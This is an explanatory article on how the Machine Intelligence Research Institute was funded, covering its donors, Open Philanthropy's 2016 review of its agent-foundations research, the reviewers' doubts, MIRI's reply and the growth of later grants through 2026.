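# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was funded after Open Philanthropy's last grant in 2020

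## What is MIRI, and who are its main funders?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the danger of AI systems more capable than any human, and is one of the oldest organisations in that field. For years its staff did mathematical research meant to make such systems safe to build. According to MIRI (2025), that phase ended in about 2022, and MIRI now argues that the world needs to stop the race to build such systems. It has a communications team of roughly seven people and a technical governance team, which researches how governments could write, monitor and enforce limits on AI development. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025, and it depends on donations. Even its bestselling 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

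### Origins and name

Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and time. It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000. Its stated mission was to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". From 2006 to 2012 it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

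The institute agreed to take its present name when it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In announcing the new name, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan, and that university departments tend to choose very general names for the same reason. The institute had also handed its work on teaching rationality to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with research. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), published a month after that announcement, described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical work.

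In 2025 MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research. But Open Philanthropy, which became its largest institutional funder, wrote in 2016 that MIRI had spent several years mainly on public writing, influencing intellectuals and the Summit, and had done full-time technical research only since 2013. MIRI's own announcements from 2013 fit Open Philanthropy's account better. MIRI was therefore returning to earlier work when it took up public persuasion in the 2020s.

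### Agent foundations

MIRI's main research after 2013 was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. This work was meant as groundwork for safe AI. One of its central problems is logical uncertainty, or how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

The digit of pi at decimal place 10^100 is either a 7 or it isn't, and a known procedure would settle the question, but no computer could finish the calculation. A sensible person asked to bet would put the chance of a 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory rules that answer out. If statement A logically implies statement B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. The definition of pi has probability 1 and implies what the digit is, so the true digit must also have probability 1 and the other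 nine must have probability 0. In effect, the theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows, and it gives no guidance to one who hasn't. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to explain why one in ten is a better guess than one in two before anyone has done the calculation, and how the guess should change as partial results come in.

This matters for AI because a computer program's output is a mathematical fact of this kind. A machine that has to predict what another program, or a modified copy of itself, will do often cannot run the program to find out. MIRI treated this as a related problem, "reflective reasoning", which is about how to design a system that reasons reliably about computations similar or identical to its own. Of the five recent results MIRI chose for Open Philanthropy to review in 2016, four dealt with logical uncertainty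 and one with reflective reasoning. The reviewers ended up doubting the programme's value. By then MIRI had also announced, in May 2016, another research agenda that was closer to ordinary machine learning.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate organisations and recommend grants, most of which are paid for by the foundation Good Ventures. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up Good Ventures to give away their fortune. For example, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) lists a $3.75M award to MIRI, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

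Moskovitz can also give without going through the grantmaker. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists the $10M gift of early 2026 under his own name, with no mention of Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped develop the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet telephone service Skype. Fortune (2020) reported that he invested his money from Skype in other European technology companies, and cited another publication's estimate that he was worth $900M in 2019. He co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. His giving has since grown, and *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* put the grants funded by his donations in 2024 at $51M.

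Fortune traced Tallinn's worry about AI to an early investment in the London company DeepMind. His support for MIRI dates back to at least 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile-software startup, promised to match every donation made before 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. Under a matching pledge like this, the donor gives only as much as the recipient raises from others. Tallinn's endorsement also mattered to the institute. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a representative of the institute, pressed on why so few impressive people vouched for it, named Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as probably the two biggest names.

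Some of Tallinn's money reached MIRI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, founded in 2017 to help university research groups. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Tallinn gave about $5M to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, and BERI gave MIRI $100,000 that month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2M from Tallinn that BERI passed on. It evaluates applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival and recommends grants to donors, chiefly Tallinn.

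No exact figure exists for what Tallinn gave MIRI before SFF, but MIRI's donor lists set limits on the amount. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* list credited Tallinn with $1,085,447 in total. SFF was not listed, although in 2020 it had recommended that Tallinn fund two grants to MIRI, totalling $823,000. MIRI probably counted those grants under Tallinn's name, in which case the earlier direct gifts came to only about $262,000.

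The same list shows $1,101,000 from BERI. Tallinn was BERI's largest known backer, having given over $7M by July 2022 according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. But Open Philanthropy had also given BERI more than $3.3M, so BERI's donations to MIRI can't all be attributed to Tallinn. Even if they were, adding them to his own donations would give a total below $2.2M. The Thiel Foundation, an early patron that later stopped giving, gave $1,627,000.

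People who made money in cryptocurrency are the other large group of donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000 each, and five of them are connected to cryptocurrency: three anonymous investors in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network; Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum; and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems. One of the anonymous investors, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is first on the list, ahead of Open Philanthropy. The list is incomplete, since it omits SFF and Moskovitz.

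### Reading the figures

Most of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI was general support, which an organisation may spend on anything it does. Besides the $3.75M grant from 2017, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists a general support grant of $2,652,500 from 2019 and a $150,000 grant from 2018 for a single project, an "AI Safety Retraining Program". A project grant adds to an organisation's income but doesn't make it freer to hire or change direction.

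A time-restricted gift is one that the recipient may spend only in certain years or after a certain date. American charities generally record the full amount of an unconditional promise as income in the year the donor makes it, so a gift for several years' work can make income look high in one year and low in the following ones. Multi-year grants have the same effect, such as the $3.75M grant of 2017, which covered three years and averaged $1.25M a year. Smaller shifts happen at the turn of every year. For example, MIRI first counted just over $1.6M in donations to its December 2025 fundraiser and later raised the figure to $1.8M, partly because it added cheques that donors had posted before 31 December.

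In 2016 MIRI held between $2.4M and $2.6M in reserves, enough for about fifteen months at its budget of about $2M a year. It expected to have $10M at the end of 2025, before counting that winter's donations. That would also last about fifteen months at $8M a year, its middle projection for the next year's spending. MIRI aims for two years of reserves, or $16M at that rate, so it set out to raise $6M.

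Hosted projects, which are separate undertakings whose grants pass through MIRI's accounts without paying for MIRI's own work, cause the most confusion. The main example is AI Impacts, which researches the likely course of AI development, and a more recent one is the Eisenstat Research Program. Each entry in SFF's grant list has an organisation and a "receiving charity", the legal body that takes the money. For the second half of 2022, the list has $546,000 for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity, and nothing for MIRI itself. Adding up the grants by receiving charity would therefore credit MIRI with $546,000 that it could not spend on its own staff.

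Lifetime totals raise the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's total in MIRI's list rose by nearly $1.2M, from $14,758,050 in November 2021 to $15,925,143 in the April 2026 version, *Top Contributors*, although Open Philanthropy made no general-support grant to MIRI in that period. AI Impacts names Open Philanthropy among its supporters, so money for that hosted project may explain part of the increase. MIRI does not break down the total or state whether the $3,372,000 listed for SFF includes money for hosted projects.

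### Main events, 2016 to 2026

- **2016:** Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI's research and makes a first grant of $500,000.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy recommends $3.75M over three years.
- **2018:** Open Philanthropy gives $150,000 for the retraining programme.
- **2019:** Open Philanthropy gives $2,652,500 in general support. SFF begins work. MIRI holds its last fundraiser for six years.
- **2020:** Open Philanthropy makes its last general-support grant to MIRI, about $7.7M. SFF recommends its first grants for MIRI's own work.
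- **2021:** MIRI receives two gifts in cryptocurrency worth about $20M together.
- **About 2022:** Technical research ceases to be MIRI's main focus.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **December 2025:** MIRI's fundraiser brings in $3.4M, of which $1.6M is a match through SFF.
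- **Early 2026:** Moskovitz gives MIRI $10M, and an anonymous donor gives $2.9M.

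## What did Open Philanthropy doubt about MIRI's research?

When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it published a long account of its "strong reservations" about the research. Its staff doubted that MIRI had made much progress on agent foundations, and that further progress would do much to make advanced AI safer. The account gave the opinions of three people, including Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute much more harshly four years earlier.

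### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and from which Open Philanthropy later grew. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it and said that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would. The post became the most upvoted ever on LessWrong, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

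The institute hoped to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked such a design, switching it on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of software, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. If developers could build very capable AI as a tool, they could use it to help solve the safety problem, and earlier theories of Friendliness would hardly matter.

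Karnofsky had already argued about this with Jaan Tallinn in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn admitted that it was hard to assess the value of safety tools so long before the AI they were meant for existed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his objection. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

Karnofsky had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested its own abilities, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. By 2016 the institute had full-time researchers, so Open Philanthropy could examine its research papers.

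### How the 2016 review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff, because a grant would pay for more new staff and it wanted to know what they would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, because he was one of its four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the advisors read each of the four results that had been written up. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and kept their names secret.

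Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, told MIRI beforehand that the outsiders would judge how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisors would judge whether such results reduced the danger from AI. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and talked with its staff many times. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a whole day to compare their impressions.

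All five results belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations with the most problems ready to work on. MIRI's statement of the programme, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, describes the goal as designing an AI system that would reliably pursue some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined, which was a separate problem from choosing good objectives.

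### The four written results

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper was about a program that replaces itself with a new version, but only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version has to be able to do the same with its own successor. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply assume that whatever its successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution was to assume that a number of extremely large infinite sets exist. A program that assumes n + 1 of these sets can trust any proof that relies on only n, so it can approve a successor that assumes one fewer. The chain of successors eventually runs out, but the designer can make it as long as they like. Fallenstein and Kumar built this approach into HOL, a logic that computers can use to check proofs.

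"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, was about logical uncertainty. No program can compute a complete and consistent set of probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that takes a statement and a number n, which controls how long it computes, and returns a provisional probability. As n grows, these probabilities converge and become consistent with one another. The definition of inductive coherence also requires the program's probabilities to converge along any sequence of statements in which each implies the next.

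Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote about predicting the results of long computations, where the right answers arrive late and there is no limit to how late. A standard method in machine learning combines the predictions of several forecasters and gives the most weight to those with the best record. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a whole batch of outcomes will be all ones or all zeros, and the learner sees none of them until the batch is over. The right forecast for each batch is 50%. But after a batch of ones, the forecaster who always predicts a one has the best record, so the standard method follows that forecaster into the next batch, which is just as likely to be all zeros. If the batches keep getting longer, the latest one always outweighs the earlier record, and the method never learns to forecast 50%. The paper's algorithm avoids this by comparing forecasters on outcomes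 spaced far enough apart that each one is known before the next is forecast. If one of the forecasters is optimal, the algorithm's forecasts become as good as possible in the long run.

The fourth paper was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on what should count as a good approximation to an answer that would take too long to compute. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it.

### Logical induction

The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. It grew out of a conflict between the methods in two of the papers above. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explained that the method in "Inductive Coherence" assigns probabilities that respect logical relationships, so if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than 1. The method in the paper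 on delayed answers assigns probabilities that follow observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should give a distant digit the same probability of being a 5 as of being a 3, even though nobody has proved that all digits are equally common. A good reasoner would do both, and logical induction does, although the simplest ways of achieving each turned out to be incompatible.

The algorithm works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the algorithm prices the ticket from $0 to $1, and this price is its probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover slowly settles one statement after another. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast and bet according to fixed rules. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader can keep its possible losses within a fixed limit while its possible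 winnings grow without limit.

Suppose tickets for "this digit of pi is a 7" kept selling at 20 cents, digit after digit. As far as anyone can tell, a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sold these tickets would pay out only 10 cents on average and could keep profiting forever. To prevent this, the price has to move towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than that. Logic constrains prices in a similar way. If the tickets for "this digit is a 7" and "this digit is a 3" together cost more than $1, a trader could sell both for a guaranteed profit, because at most one of them can pay out $1.

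This gives a single reason for two kinds of good behaviour that had seemed to conflict. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares did not see slowness as a failing in this kind of work. When a reviewer objected to the running time of "Inductive Coherence", he replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so any algorithm was progress.

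MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, the result it was proudest of, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Before the 2016 decision, only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of the result and reviewed it, so it received less scrutiny than the others. A favourable outside review came too late to affect the decision.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the three finished papers. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but that one of them could probably finish it in well under a year. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

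The paper on delayed answers did worst. One reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the central proof. The two estimates differ widely, so the reviewers' figures for difficulty are only rough.

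One advisor called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they did not expect future AI to work mainly by proving theorems. Another advisor had similar doubts but found it about as promising as other proposals in the field, most of which they also considered speculative.

Open Philanthropy published only one advisor's review of "Inductive Coherence." The advisor objected that a program could satisfy the paper's definition while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would eventually correct it. An AI system has to act after a limited amount of thinking, so its safety depends on whether it is reasonable at that point. The advisor preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular method of training AI systems by reward. Researchers had noticed that Q-learning makes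 systems overestimate how good their situations are, and had designed a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects this and performs better in practice.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research that Open Philanthropy might fund. It described the second conclusion as particularly tentative. Some advisors thought versions of the research could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about such questions for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic. The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety, though some thought it could help.

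The best-known line of the review compares everything the reviewers had read with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. The comparison is harsh for an organisation that spent $1.65M in 2015, but it covers only five results, not everything MIRI's researchers did in those 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to choose the five partly from the work of newer staff. They did not include a paper on another problem that Soares had also listed, which he expected outsiders to find more impressive than the HOL paper or Kosoy's draft.

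The advisors agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on examples, and no one writes down the rules the resulting system reasons by. A theory of ideal reasoning helps an engineer design a reasoner from explicit principles, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a trained network. One advisor said in the published reviews that such a network's reliability is ultimately something to find out by experiment. If powerful AI were further away or came from a different method, there would be more time to turn the theory into something engineers could use.

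### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5M a year. A grant of $1.5M a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop putting effort into fundraising. Open Philanthropy rejected that amount mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had led some mainstream AI researchers to dismiss the problem of giving AI the right goals, or to avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from Taylor, a recent hire, almost no practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works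 best when done close to the most advanced machine learning.

Open Philanthropy still had several reasons to give MIRI a grant. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work and MIRI had been thinking about AI risk long before most others. If it was wrong, a grant would be very valuable, because ordinary funders were unlikely to support such unusual research. MIRI had also written in depth about the problem of AI goals as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had given early help to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded. Its new machine learning agenda might go better than agent foundations, although Open Philanthropy wasn't confident about that. To a lesser extent, the grant was also meant to compensate for the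 time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. It expected to give similar amounts to academic researchers who were good but not among the very best, though it added that this did not mean MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. It expected to stop funding MIRI around then unless it saw a stronger case for the research, good results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

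### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave probabilities for each paper and later published them. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what happened.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% / 65% / 10% | Good: an "important milestone" |
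| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Middling to poor: neither reviewer was impressed |
| Delayed answers | 35% / 57% / 8% | Poor: one reviewer thought it added very little |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

He was mostly right about the verdicts. He was clearly wrong only about the HOL paper, which its reviewer judged more kindly than he expected. He was less accurate about errors. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found several problems in the main proof about delayed answers. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

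Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of Garrabrant's papers was compelling on its own, and said the interesting part was how they related to each other. But he didn't accept that the research was aimed at the wrong target. He said MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing what a program will do, not because the goal was to build AI out of theorem-provers. He also expected any advanced AI to face questions that it couldn't fully work out. He thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

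Open Philanthropy also recorded MIRI's prediction that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, an unfavourable review would be only weak evidence that MIRI hadn't made such progress. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. An unfavourable review would then lower that chance only to about 47%.

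Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this in an email that Soares published with his comments. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would have simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, it's only a weak criticism that a student could reproduce a result in two days, but the praise for the HOL paper, which was largely for its difficulty, also counts for little.

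The reception of the HOL paper counts against MIRI's prediction. An outsider with no long briefing from MIRI understood the paper, praised it and saw its connection to self-updating software, so the reviewers could recognise at least some good work of this kind. The advisors' doubts are also harder to attribute to a lack of background. Christiano, the most sympathetic of them, knew MIRI's research well, and the group as a whole still wasn't persuaded. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that the papers were not major technical achievements. It is much weaker evidence about whether the theory would eventually have mattered, because that depended on what kind of AI people would build and how soon, which the reviewers could only guess.

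Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to such a review, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and others. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve its chosen problems.

### Dewey's essay of 2017

Open Philanthropy had left most of its detailed reasoning out of the 2016 account and promised to write more. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, supplied some of it in a personal capacity. He had found MIRI's case hard to state precisely. He spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions, but he and his colleagues did not find them persuasive, and he settled on a simple one. In that version, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough, and even a small mistake in its design could be catastrophic.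 Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they need to develop one first.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He accepted that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that everyone should worry about an advanced AI that nobody could describe well enough to trust. But he mainly doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to real systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete description of ideal reasoning, built up from axioms, to fix or prevent a problem in an actual AI system. He also expected good basic science to win over more AI researchers than MIRI's had. He thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities might have put people off, as he thought they had with its work on decision theory, which he considered good philosophy that few philosophers had taken up. But other ideas from MIRI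 had attracted AI researchers, so he thought style was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Because of these doubts, Dewey put the probability at about 20% that MIRI's research would significantly help people build AI that does what its operators intend, assuming the research reached maturity and little other safety research existed. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. An AI trained this way could have an imperfect understanding of human values as long as it knew enough to ask before doing anything drastic. If this worked, MIRI's theory would add little, so Dewey lowered his estimate to around 10%.

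In the comments on the essay, Soares called Dewey's version of the argument a decent summary but denied that MIRI expected every small bug to cause a catastrophe. He meant early decisions that look minor but are hard to undo later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes in programs. He compared the theory MIRI wanted to probability theory, which AI researchers use to understand why their methods work even when they can't apply it exactly.

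Wei Dai, an independent thinker on decision theory, objected to the comparison with Christiano's approach. He argued that far fewer people had examined Christiano's approach, so it might look better only because critics had not yet found its problems. Christiano replied that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that many of their difficulties would turn up in MIRI's programme too. Another commenter pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured safety research based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at the AI company OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Someone else answered that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. Still, none of the four advisors was committed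 to agent foundations at the time, which could have affected their judgement of which research looked promising.

Readers also disagreed about what 10% implied for funding. One commenter thought that a 10% chance of making the difference to human survival would justify putting every available person on the problem. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of the essay, quoted the argument that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring, so supporting it covered a possibility that others neglected. Dewey partly agreed. He was keen to support some of the work because few others would fund it, but he thought other safety research did more to draw new people into the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

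The case for the research was still hard to state in 2020. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* was an attempt that year to identify the possible reasons for making highly reliable agent design (HRAD) the main priority in AI safety.

### How the doubts look in 2026

The advisors' warning about deep learning has held up well. Ten of their 20 years have passed, and the leading AI systems are large trained networks of the kind they had in mind. MIRI turned away from technical research in about 2022, after a later research programme had also failed, and in doing so conceded that its mathematics would not be ready in time. That doesn't show that the mathematics was worthless, and people who know the work well still disagree about whether it was.

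Some of them debated it in August 2026, in the comments on *What just happened?*, a history of AI safety by the researcher Richard Ngo (2026). Ngo thinks highly of agent foundations. He compared the theory it might lead to with expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, which changed the way many people think about decisions. One sceptic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory as clean as those in physics. Someone answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin.

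An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work lies behind one of the field's better-known results on cooperation between programs, called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. They did not see much connection between it and the safety of the AI systems that companies are now developing. Because this person enjoys the subject, their opinion supports the 2016 doubts more strongly than another outsider's would. Another commenter recalled an interview in which Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, said he did his "crying in 2015", and took this to mean that he already expected superhuman AI to arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. If that reading is right, he shared the advisors' worry about time before they wrote their reviews.

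Open Philanthropy's preference for safety research close to machine learning has held up less well over the past decade. In a follow-up, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo argues that safety researchers who worked this way played a major part in making AI more capable, and helped the three leading AI companies move faster in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his warning that people are repeating the mistake with safety research that closely resembles ordinary capabilities research. Several commenters on the original post questioned this. One suggested that making AI more capable was always the easier problem, so it isn't clear that a better path existed. Another thought that at least one of the companies had done more good safety research than whichever company would have taken its place. Even if Ngo is right about the harm,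 it doesn't follow that agent foundations would have succeeded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's distance from machine learning among its reservations, though it also valued the variety MIRI's unusual approach brought to the field. Ngo's history is a further reason to think the distance was partly an advantage.

In the same debate, Dai said he believed a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving AI, which he considered reckless. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016, and added that the first step of the plan was to solve agent foundations, so if MIRI failed, it would not do much damage. Dai cited plans from around 2013, which as far as he could find MIRI did not clearly retract until much later. He also cited what a former MIRI researcher had told him about its recruiting. The budget that Open Philanthropy discussed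 with MIRI at the time, however, was for nine core researchers, four to eight people supporting them, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI planned to put any money beyond that into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

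## Why did the grants grow while the doubts remained?

Open Philanthropy made four more awards to MIRI between 2017 and 2020, and the last was about fifteen times the size of the 2016 grant. In that time it announced only one change in its opinion of the research, and that change was more about the quality of MIRI's mathematics than its usefulness for safety. Most of the growth had other causes. MIRI was spending more every year, and Open Philanthropy had decided to pay for about half of its budget. From 2019, a committee set the amounts by a method that didn't require its members to agree on whether the research was good.

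### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75M over three years for general support. It had planned to reassess the research in 2018, but renewed and increased the funding early. One of its two main reasons was the very positive review of logical induction that had come too late for the 2016 decision. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors thought highly of them. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

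This eased one of the two doubts from 2016, about whether MIRI's results were impressive as mathematics. It did much less to ease the other, about whether such results would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy said that the balance of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value. But it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

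A funder can doubt that research will succeed and still have good reason to give it more money. Suppose it thinks a line of research has a 2% chance of making an enormous difference, and a good review raises that estimate to 4%. The funder still expects the research to fail, but the expected benefit of supporting it has doubled. Open Philanthropy calls this approach "hits-based" giving, in which it accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. It would not have made a comparable grant to just any laboratory because of one such review. The review counted for more in MIRI's case because Open Philanthropy already valued MIRI's long history with the problem and its unusual perspective.

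The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach above all others. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI could have given that impression. By late 2017 it had made several more, including one of $30M to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy set the amount with a new aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says that MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. The grant provided half of that estimate, $1.25M a year, so the estimate must have been $2.5M a year. MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, because the organisation would then be in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy stopped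 funding it. It was willing to consider giving more if MIRI found good uses for the money and other donors also gave more. From then on, MIRI could receive larger grants by growing, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy came to think more highly of agent foundations.

### The bet between Lewis and Shulman

Soon after the 2016 review, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would rate MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won and chose MIRI. Lewis paid cheerfully and took some comfort in the thought that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

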